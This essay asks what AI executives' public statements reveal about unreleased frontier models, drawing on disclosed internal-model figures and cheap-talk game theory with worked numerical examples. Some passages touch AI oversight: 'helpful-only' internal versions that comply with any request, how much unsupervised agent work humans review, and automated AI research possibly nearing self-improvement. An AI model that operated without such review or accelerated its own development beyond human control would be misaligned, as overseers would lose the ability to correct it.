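# AI executives' public statements as evidence about unreleased capabilities

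## What outsiders can know about unreleased AI models

The companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Their executives can see how those models perform, while investors, legislators and most researchers have to rely on what the companies publish and what their leaders say in essays, interviews and posts. Economists use the term "private information" for what a speaker knows and a listener does not, which here means the company's internal test results and plans.

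Four speakers matter most. Sam Altman, head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company knew how to build AGI. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has forecast "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, where researchers have called human-level AI plausible by 2030. Elon Musk, founder of xAI, which develops the Grok models, has said that AI will probably outdo people at any cognitive task within ten years. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects most of these forecasts.

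Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but companies define it differently. OpenAI has written of systems "generally smarter than humans", and Google DeepMind of AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system could meet DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's. Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" for AI that is at or above the level of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works autonomously in very many copies. The "country of geniuses" is another name for the same thing.

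### Why companies keep models internal

An unreleased model is one that a company has trained but not made available to the public. Companies already use many such models for their own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, which excludes systems still being built. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too.

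The definition is wider because the same underlying model can do more inside a company than outside it. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read the company's code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. An outsider who tests the public product is therefore not testing quite what the staff use, even when both run on the same model.

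Companies hold models back for several reasons, including cost and security risk, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos illustrates both. The public learned of Mythos through an accidental data leak in March 2026, after which Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early-access customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning* quotes the leaked drafts, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Anthropic also warned in the drafts that such models could exploit software vulnerabilities faster than defenders could respond, and it planned to start with a small group of customers who would evaluate cybersecurity uses.

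Competition gives companies another motive to keep models internal. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in these companies, so a model that can do part of their work is worth more as a research tool than as a product. The first company to automate research gets further ahead, and keeping the tool to itself denies competitors its benefits. They expected that some advanced systems would only ever be used internally.

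In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily. The company told the news site Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that by November more than two dozen sources were telling a reporter that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Some were employees who feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

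Outsiders can infer little about a model's capabilities from the fact that it hasn't been released. A company may withhold a model because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run, or because it was an experiment.

### What the companies disclosed in late 2026

Outsiders know considerably more than they did in 2025, when Stix and colleagues quoted an international expert report's statement that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he wrote that laboratories rarely share such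 data.

Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released. They also show scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below come from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which described the charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Anthropic model | Status | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
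|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | released | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | released | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | unreleased | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | unreleased | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | unreleased | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model, which Kaplan identifies as the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. That gap is larger than the 4.7-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The August model was also unreleased but scored below Fable 5.2, so unreleased models are not always stronger than public ones.

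Outsiders cannot infer from an index score whether the November model can run a research project or find a new class of software flaw. They know even less about OpenAI's best internal model. Its loss on OpenAI's own code was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for the public GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no index score for the internal model. Loss alone is a poor guide because it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it on tasks with rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points worse on the AECI.

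Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described Model 1 and Model 2 in words. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos 5 and quotes the description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Readers can infer very little from "somewhat" about the size of the difference.

The same report allows a rare comparison between public and private wording. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in this version the company put its central estimate just below two, thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, and considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators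 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was not false, but it left most readers with a lower number in mind than the one the company was working with.

### What they did not disclose

METR had unusually deep access, but the public saw only part of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions. For example, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already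 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The evaluators also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about it. Executives who make public statements may therefore not have a settled view of what the data mean, even though they have better data than outsiders.

Leaving out unreleased models can change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails when internal models are included, and the estimated speedup rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

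Charnock and colleagues list what they think companies should reveal about internal models, and the list doubles as an inventory of what outsiders generally lack:

- how an internal model relates to the public ones, and how it scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research
- what share of the company's internal computing goes to it
- which tasks it does, and whether it works unsupervised for minutes, hours or days
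- how much of its work on the training of new models a human expert reviews
- how staff have tested the safeguards, and who has access

Companies have published some information about unreleased models. For example, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it. But there is no standard procedure for such disclosures, and Charnock and colleagues concede that companies have some legitimate reasons to withhold information. Details of computing use can alert rivals to a new training run, and details of safeguards can help attackers evade them.

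A released product generates evidence whether or not its maker cooperates, since users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal model generates no such evidence, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist or what they can do. The law provides little of the missing information. In Kwon and Casper's reading, as of January 2026, California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential, omit the underlying test data and are not independently checked. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register, but not to register their internal systems. The European Union's code of practice requires detailed reports once a company places a model on the market.

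Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It has begun to publish figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how it allocates computing power, and it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), proposing that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

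When companies don't disclose how capable a model is, analysts often estimate its likely strength from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Kaplan's December post undermined that method. He wrote that public estimates of Claude models' training compute had typically been too high, and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. "Most" allows for exceptions, and in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

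The analysts misjudged the cost of producing the released models' performance. Their error doesn't show that the models are weaker than people thought, since anyone can measure what released models do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms had made compute an insufficient indicator of capability. The number of chips a company owns is therefore a worse guide than before to what it has built with them, so outsiders rely more on what executives say.

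### Capabilities, methods and dates

Some executives' statements about advanced AI describe a capability the company has now, such as Amodei's report, which Kwon and Casper cite, that AI was writing about 90% of Anthropic's code. Such a claim is true or false when the executive makes it, and the right evidence is test results, the model's output or access to the model. Insiders have the greatest advantage over outsiders in judging these claims because they can check them directly.

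Altman's remark about knowing how to build AGI concerns a method he believes will work. It does not imply that any existing model, released or not, is close to AGI. Evidence for it would be results from smaller experiments, or a record of the method continuing to work as the company scales it up. An executive may have seen such results in private, but predicting whether they will carry over to a system nobody has built requires scientific judgment, and a sincere and well-informed person can get it wrong.

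An executive's date for a future capability is a forecast or, sometimes, only a goal. Altman has set OpenAI the goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Outsiders can judge such dates by the speaker's past record with dates and the trends behind the forecast. A date also reveals a little about the present, since an executive who expects AGI in two years presumably does not think the company's strongest internal model already qualifies. How much that rules out depends on how the executive defines AGI.

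Listeners can mistake a statement about knowledge ("we know how") or a forecast ("by 2027") for a claim that the company already has the capability in the lab.

### The likelihood ratio

Even a plain claim about a present capability may deserve little weight. The standard tool for deciding how much is the likelihood ratio: how probable the statement is if the capability exists, divided by how probable it is if the capability does not. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, then gives

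odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is close to AGI, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The chief executive then announces, "We are close." If this executive would say so 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, perhaps because optimism helps to raise money, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The new odds are 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.281, or a probability of about 22%.

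Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such situations, the company is close in 20, and the executive says it is close in 18 of them. In the other 80, the company is not close, but the executive says it is in 64. Of the 82 announcements, 18 are true, or 22%.

The executive in the example usually says "we are close" when it is true, but the statement is weak evidence because the executive also says it in 80% of the cases where it is false. If that figure were only 10%, the statement would be nine times as likely when true as when false, and the outsider's belief would have jumped to 69%. An outsider interpreting a statement therefore has to ask how likely this person would have been to make it even if it were false. Neither confident wording nor the speaker's seniority shows this.

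Hearing the same thing from several executives doesn't help much either. If four executives with these habits each independently said "we are close", the belief would rise from 20% to about 29%. Agreement among heads of rival AI companies should raise it by less, because they are hardly independent: they see similar results, court many of the same investors and respond to one another's announcements.

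## Cheap talk: what a claim that costs nothing can convey

The 80% rate at which the executive announced "we are close" when it was false was an assumption. Game theorists derive such habits from what a speaker wants the listener to do. In their models, there is a limit to what a rational listener can learn from words alone, and under some conditions the listener can learn nothing.

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing to make, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked at the time. An executive's remark in an interview that an unreleased model is close to AGI usually fits this definition. The term implies nothing about honesty. Cheap talk can be true, and some lies are not cheap talk because the speaker risks punishment, as a witness does when lying under oath.

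Economists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals and from checkable disclosure. A costly signal works because it is harder to send for a speaker who lacks the quality being signaled. In checkable disclosure, a speaker can show or withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, points out that the messages open to a speaker then depend on the truth, whereas in cheap talk anyone can say anything. A company that has not proved a theorem cannot publish the proof, but its chief executive can say "we are close to AGI" whatever the company has in-house. Wolitzky also distinguishes cheap talk from commitment. A company that commits in advance to publishing a test score, good or bad, could convey more than one whose executives choose their words after seeing the score.

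### Why listeners cannot take every claim at face value

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A speaker observes some fact about the world, called the state, and sends a message to a listener who cannot see the state. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Both want a higher action when the state is higher, but the speaker always wants a somewhat higher action than the listener does. The difference between the actions they want is called the bias.

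Here the speaker is an executive, and the state is the capability of the company's strongest unreleased model. The listener might be an investor deciding how much to invest. Both want investment to be higher when the model is better, but the executive wants more than a fully informed investor would choose.

If the listener believed every claim, a speaker with a bias of 0.05 would claim 0.55 when the true state was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. A listener who knew the bias would subtract 0.05, so the speaker would need to claim 0.60 to get the same result, and the listener would then have to subtract more. Exact, honest claims are therefore not an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone.

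The argument depends on the speaker being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example in which the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the bias is 3/16, a speaker at 0 wants an action of 3/16. Claiming 1/4 leads to an action only 1/16 too high, while telling the truth leads to one 3/16 too low, so the speaker lies. If the bias is under 1/8, even the smallest lie overshoots by more than the truth falls short, so the speaker tells the truth. An outsider may therefore get a more honest answer to a question with a few widely spaced answers ("does it work unsupervised for minutes, hours or days?") than to one that allows slight exaggeration ("how good is it?").

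Crawford and Sobel showed that when the state lies on a continuous scale, in every equilibrium the speaker divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range the state is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof and confirmed the theorem in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the state and the listener ignores them. Neither gains by changing alone, because the speaker can't influence a listener who ignores them and the listener can't learn anything from unrelated words. The model therefore gives only an upper limit on what cheap talk can convey.

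### The standard case in numbers

In the usual worked example, the listener initially considers every state between 0 and 1 equally likely. The listener's loss is the squared distance between the action and the state. The speaker's loss is calculated the same way, except that the distance is measured from the state plus a bias, *b*.

A listener who knows only that the state lies in a certain range does best by acting on its midpoint. A speaker exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, or speakers near the boundary would switch. The boundary speaker's ideal action, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. Rearranging that condition gives

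length of a range = length of the range below it + 4*b*.

With *N* ranges, these increments add up to 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must be less than the scale's length of 1. For *b* = 0.05, the total is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so there can be at most three distinct messages. With three, the lowest range has a length of (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, and each of the others is 0.2 longer than the one before.

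| Message | States in which the speaker sends it | Listener's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| high | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The highest claim is believable because it is also the vaguest, covering more than half the scale. A speaker at 0.40 would like an action of 0.45. The middle message produces 0.30 and the high one 0.73, which is further from 0.45, so this speaker sends the middle message, which is accurate. If the high message covered a narrower range closer to the 0.47 boundary, speakers below the boundary would want to use it too.

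The messages convey less information as the bias grows, and the drop is quick. The last column below measures that information as the reduction in the listener's average squared error, assuming the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | Most messages possible | States covered by the highest claim | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 63% |
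| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 to 1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

From a bias of 0.25 upwards, the speaker conveys nothing, although speaker and listener still agree that a better model deserves a higher action.

For AI, let 0 stand for the weakest unreleased model an outsider thinks the company might have, and 1 for the strongest. With a bias of 0.05, an executive can in effect make only three statements: "it's a modest update", "it's a real step forward" and "we are close to AGI". Executives with models at 0.5 and 0.98 would both make the last one. An outsider who hears it should raise the probability that the model is above 0.9 from 10% to about 19%, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. The statement is therefore some evidence, but a bias of 0.05 assumes that the executive's interests nearly match the outsider's.

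An executive whose model is at 0.98 has no words that would distinguish it from one at 0.85. If listeners took some phrase to mean "0.9 or above", an executive at 0.85 would use it too, and the phrase would come to cover a wider range. Central bankers face a similar limit. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) describes how the economist Jeremy Stein adapted the cheap-talk model to the US Federal Reserve and found that its announcements about future policy could be credible but never completely precise.

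The speaker in the example sometimes uses the lower messages because he wants the listener to overestimate the state only up to a point. An executive who wants to sound as capable as possible in every circumstance has no such limit, and Wolitzky notes that cheap talk then conveys nothing if the listener has only a yes-or-no choice and the speaker always wants the same answer. The example also assumes that the speaker wants the state to be overestimated. If the executive is talking to a regulator and wants the model to seem weaker than it is, the order of the table reverses and the most modest claim becomes the vaguest.

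### When exaggeration has a price

People who make public statements usually have some reason not to lie. They may fear a penalty if the truth comes out, have to spend effort making the numbers look right, or simply dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a disincentive to Crawford and Sobel's model and makes it increase with the size of the lie.

One might expect this to make speakers honest. In Kartik's equilibrium almost everyone exaggerates instead, and listeners correct for it. In his version of the standard case, a speaker whose state is *t* makes a claim *r* such that

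*r* − *t* = (*b*/*k*) × (1 − e<sup>−*kr*/*b*</sup>),

where *k* is the intensity of the lying cost. Take *b* = 0.25, at which pure cheap talk conveys nothing, and *k* = 1, which means that an exaggeration of a given size hurts the speaker as much as an action that misses the speaker's ideal by the same distance. Solving Kartik's equations gives these results:

| True state | What the speaker claims | What the listener concludes |
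|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0.66 or above | 1 | between 0.66 and 1, on average 0.83 |

Below 0.66, the listener can work out the state exactly by discounting the claim. The speaker still has to exaggerate, because listeners expect it. A speaker at 0.50 who said "0.50" would sound like someone at 0.28. Executives who suspect that the language around AGI has become overblown may therefore keep using it because they fear what plain language would suggest about their models.

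At the top of the scale, speakers run out of bigger claims and all say the same thing. Kartik notes that on a scale with no upper limit, full separation is possible however small the lying cost, because a speaker with more to report can always claim more. In AI, a word such as "superintelligence" might let speakers claim more than "AGI", but only until companies with less to report adopt it too.

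How much information a claim conveys depends on the cost of lying. When that cost is very large, speakers come close to telling the truth, and as it approaches zero, their language becomes extremely inflated. In the standard case, talk conveys nothing if the bias exceeds the lying cost by 0.25 or more. Kartik gives the example of a stock analyst at a brokerage firm that also does underwriting for the company under review. The analyst has a reason to push the stock but is also rewarded for accuracy, and the balance between these incentives determines how much the analyst exaggerates.

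### Speaking to investors and regulators at once

Investors, regulators, rivals and possible recruits can all hear an executive's interview. Farrell and Gibbons studied the simplest version of this situation, with one speaker, two audiences and two possible states. For each audience and each state, they ask how much the speaker gains or loses if that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. The speaker can be credible in private with an audience only if the speaker gains in both states when that audience believes the truth. In public, the same condition applies to the sum of the speaker's gains and losses across the two audiences.

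Suppose a company's payoffs from being believed when it tells the truth were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Investors | Regulators | Both, in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is strong | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The model is weak | −1 | +3 | +2 |

In private, a company would tell investors that its model is strong and regulators that it is weak, whatever the truth, so neither audience could believe it. When the company speaks publicly to both, it does better by telling the truth whether the model is strong or weak, because honesty gains it more with one audience than lying would gain it with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and their example is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is profitable and its union to think it is poor.

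AI executives' public statements are credible only if telling the truth leaves the company better off, on balance, whether its model is strong or weak. Wanting to impress investors without alarming regulators is not enough. If the investors' entry for a weak model were −4 instead of −1, the sum would be −1, and a company with a weak model would also publicly claim to have a strong one. A company that cares far more about one audience in both cases will speak as if the other were absent.

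A second audience can also destroy credibility. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that could speak honestly to the capital market in private but always wants to discourage a rival from entering its business. Both audiences can learn from the firm's public statements if the capital market matters more to the firm, but neither can if keeping the rival out matters more. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found clear evidence from laboratory games that adding a second audience changed what the speaker communicated to the first.

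A speaker sometimes does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay at the firm as long as she thinks she has a fair chance. If the boss revealed which one was favored, the other would leave, so the boss gives no hint. An AI company could be in the same position if uncertainty about its models kept investors interested and regulators patient.

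### Speaking repeatedly

Executives make statements over many years, so listeners can compare earlier ones with what happened. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives and can judge them only by the speaker's conduct. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. This gives even a speaker with bad motives a reason to be accurate for a while, and the speaker can later use that credibility to deceive the listener with one well-timed falsehood.

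A record of accuracy about product launches and benchmark scores is limited evidence about a claim made when a company's funding or legal position depends on it, because an opportunistic speaker may also tell the truth when little is at stake. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable speaker always tells the truth, and an opportunistic one does so 80% of the time when little is at stake. After five accurate statements on small matters, the probability that the speaker is reliable rises from 50% to 75%. If opportunistic speakers always told the truth on small matters, no number of such statements would raise the probability above 50%.

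For reputation to keep speakers honest, listeners must also be able to check their claims eventually. They can check a forecast with a date once the date has passed, and a description of a forthcoming model once the model is released. They may never be able to check claims about a model that stays internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2, so repeated dealings with the same listeners do little to keep those claims honest.

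### How people behave in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people take every chance to gain and expect others to do the same. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested this with players who were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round a computer drew a secret number *s* from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose an action *a* from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when *a* equalled *s*, and senders when it equalled *s* + *d*, where *d* is the bias. The receiver earned 110 − 10|*s* − *a*|<sup>1.4</sup> points and the sender 110 − 10|*s* + *d* − *a*|<sup>1.4</sup>. The players later exchanged their points for dollars.

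The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 players and ran for 20 to 31 rounds. No two players met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner. Cai and Wang used four biases, chosen so that the most informative equilibrium ranged from full honesty to babbling. They measured the senders' informativeness by the correlation between the secret number and the message, and the receivers' trust by the correlation between the message and the action.

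| Bias *d* | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Message and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

In line with the main prediction, messages became less informative and receivers less trusting as the bias grew. But except at the smallest bias, where the theory predicted complete honesty, senders revealed more than predicted and receivers relied on the messages more. With *d* = 4, messages should have conveyed no information. Yet when a sender reported a 5, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%, and it averaged 3.25. A receiver who understood this pattern could have learned something from the message by assuming that the true number was probably lower.

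The messages contained real information, but receivers trusted the senders too much. So with *d* = 4 they earned 65.84 points on average, less than the 71.59 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.89, more than the predicted 29.46.

Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they heard. Others reasoned one step further, with senders naming the action they wanted the receiver to take and receivers subtracting the sender's bias. Cai and Wang classified about 75% of the players as one of these types or a more sophisticated one. The pattern persisted when they changed the payoffs and when senders had only noisy information about the number. Players showed no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds.

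Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same overcommunication among players in Taiwan. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments and confirms that messages convey less information as interests diverge, but finds little or no support for the neat ranges of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. Senders tend to overstate the true number, and receivers can learn more from their messages than the theory predicts. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) gave senders the option of spending money to back up their words. Most preferred to talk, and Kartik's model, which includes a cost of lying, fitted their behaviour best.

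These experiments are better evidence about how people in general behave than about how chief executives do. A typical player earned between 10 and 32 dollars and had no communications staff to help with messages. People who dislike misleading a stranger over a few dollars may behave differently when billions are at stake, or once they see optimism as part of their job.

### How well the theory fits AI executives

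In Crawford and Sobel's model, the speaker knows the true state of the world and says whatever serves their own interest. An AI executive may instead believe what they say. A sincere speaker can convey more than the model's equilibrium allows, because sincerity removes the incentive to mislead that makes messages vague. But a sincere claim can still be uninformative, and listeners still have to discount it if the speaker is an optimist.

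Sincerity, accuracy and informativeness are separate properties. A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it, accurate if it is true, and informative if the speaker would have been less likely to make it in a different state of the world. An enthusiast who has thought for years that AGI is imminent, whatever the latest test results, is sincere in saying so and may even be right, but listeners learn nothing about those results from the statement. "This is the best model we have ever built" is usually both sincere and accurate, but nearly every company can say it of its newest model. An executive who always overstates a model's position on the scale by exactly 0.2 is neither sincere nor accurate, but a listener who knows the habit can subtract 0.2 and recover the true position.

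For an outsider judging an unreleased model, it matters more whether executives' beliefs respond to laboratory results than whether they mean what they say, though public debate tends to focus on their sincerity. Insiders may also find the evidence ambiguous, as METR reported of Anthropic's researchers, and an optimistic executive can then sincerely interpret a wide range of results as good news.

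The theory also assumes that listeners are as shrewd as the speaker. Kartik shows that if a fraction *q* of listeners take claims at face value, the effect resembles a lying cost of intensity *q*/(1 − *q*). A speaker with a moderate bias does not want credulous listeners to overshoot too far, and so has a reason to match the claim to the state. If the bias is as large as the whole scale, credulous listeners provide no restraint, since the speaker wants them to believe the maximum in every state. Ottaviani and Squintani (2002), in *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission*, likewise found that with some naive listeners or some honest speakers, talk becomes inflated but detailed. Not everyone sees through the exaggeration, and outcomes are biased on average. A rise in a share price or public alarm after an executive's statement is thus poor evidence of what a careful listener should infer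 from the statement.

Even a speaker who only wants to impress can convey information, because capability has more than one dimension. In an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, since the seller gains nothing by misleading the buyer about that. If the values of the two goods and of the buyer's alternative are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, an executive's remark that an internal model is much better at mathematics than at writing may deserve more belief than a remark that the model is astonishing. Wolitzky warns that the argument is fragile. A company that earns more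 from one of the two skills has a reason to praise that skill whatever the truth.

In all these models except Sobel's, the listener knows the speaker's bias and corrects for it. A claim of 0.74 should be read as 0.74 from a speaker who never exaggerates and as 0.50 from the speaker in the lying-cost example. From a speaker with a bias of 0.25 and no cost of lying, the same claim conveys no information. Outsiders do not know which kind of speaker an AI executive is, and have to estimate it from what the executive stands to gain or lose.

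## What executives gain and lose by sounding close to AGI

### Investors and recruits

The clearest reason for AI executives to sound close to AGI is that it helps them raise money from investors. AI companies pay for chips and staff long before their models earn the money back. They sell shares to cover the gap, and the price of those shares depends on what buyers expect future models to do. Much of the early money comes from venture capital. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes venture capital as an industry that backs companies with no immediate profits for the chance of exponential growth. Venture investors can lose money on most of their investments and still profit if one succeeds enormously, so they care a great deal about small probabilities of a very large success.

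A statement can therefore be worth a lot of money even if it barely changes what investors believe. In the earlier example, an executive's "we are close" raised a listener's belief only from 20% to 22%. If the whole value of a $100 billion company lay in the chance that it was close, that statement would add about $10 billion. If the executive said nothing, an investor who knew the executive's habits would cut the probability to 11%, and the company's value to about $56 billion. Executives may therefore feel obliged to keep making such statements, even though investors learn almost nothing from them.

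AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, so a researcher comparing two offers has to guess, as an investor would, what each company will be worth. Many researchers also want to be present when someone builds AGI, so a laboratory that seems two years away from it appeals to them more than one that seems ten years away. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that optimistic forecasts attract both funding and talent. Funding also helps attract talent, because it pays for salaries and computing power, and well-known researchers reassure later investors.

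Researchers are harder to fool than most investors, though. They can ask former colleagues what the internal models do, and those who take the job soon see for themselves. A company that had exaggerated badly would lose some of the people it hired. This should restrain claims about existing models more than claims about the future, which new employees can't yet check.

Warning about AI's dangers helps executives recruit, as does promising progress. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. An executive who dismissed the danger would contradict many of the people the company most needs to keep.

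### Customers, rivals, governments and the public

Customers give executives reasons both to promote the next model and to play it down. A business signing a contract for several years wants a supplier that will stay ahead, which favours bold claims about the next model. But a customer who expects a far better model in three months may put off buying today's. Customers can also test what they buy, so exaggeration about released products does not last long.

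Rivals give executives a reason to hide details. Announcing that a new training method works helps every competitor, even if the announcement doesn't explain the method, and Stix and colleagues thought that companies might soon stop sharing information about their best systems. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) cites earlier work in which ordinary firms under technological competition disclosed less about their products when the information would help a rival act, but kept publishing earnings forecasts, which reveal little that rivals can use. "We are close to AGI" is similarly uninformative to rivals. Competition may therefore lead executives to leave out the specific, checkable parts of a claim and keep the boast. Ju also notes that firms ahead in AI can exaggerate to discourage newcomers, so a leading firm may even want rivals to hear the boast.

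Possible government intervention gives executives reasons to understate what their models can do. If a company says its model is close to AGI, officials may want to test it, restrict it or ask who has access. Sarma and colleagues expect laboratories to hesitate to share measurements of how far AI has automated their research, partly for fear of the regulatory consequences. Claims of a commanding lead can also attract competition authorities, and rivals who jointly call for a slower pace risk being accused of agreeing to restrict output. Companies sometimes word their statements to make progress sound smaller, as Anthropic did when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

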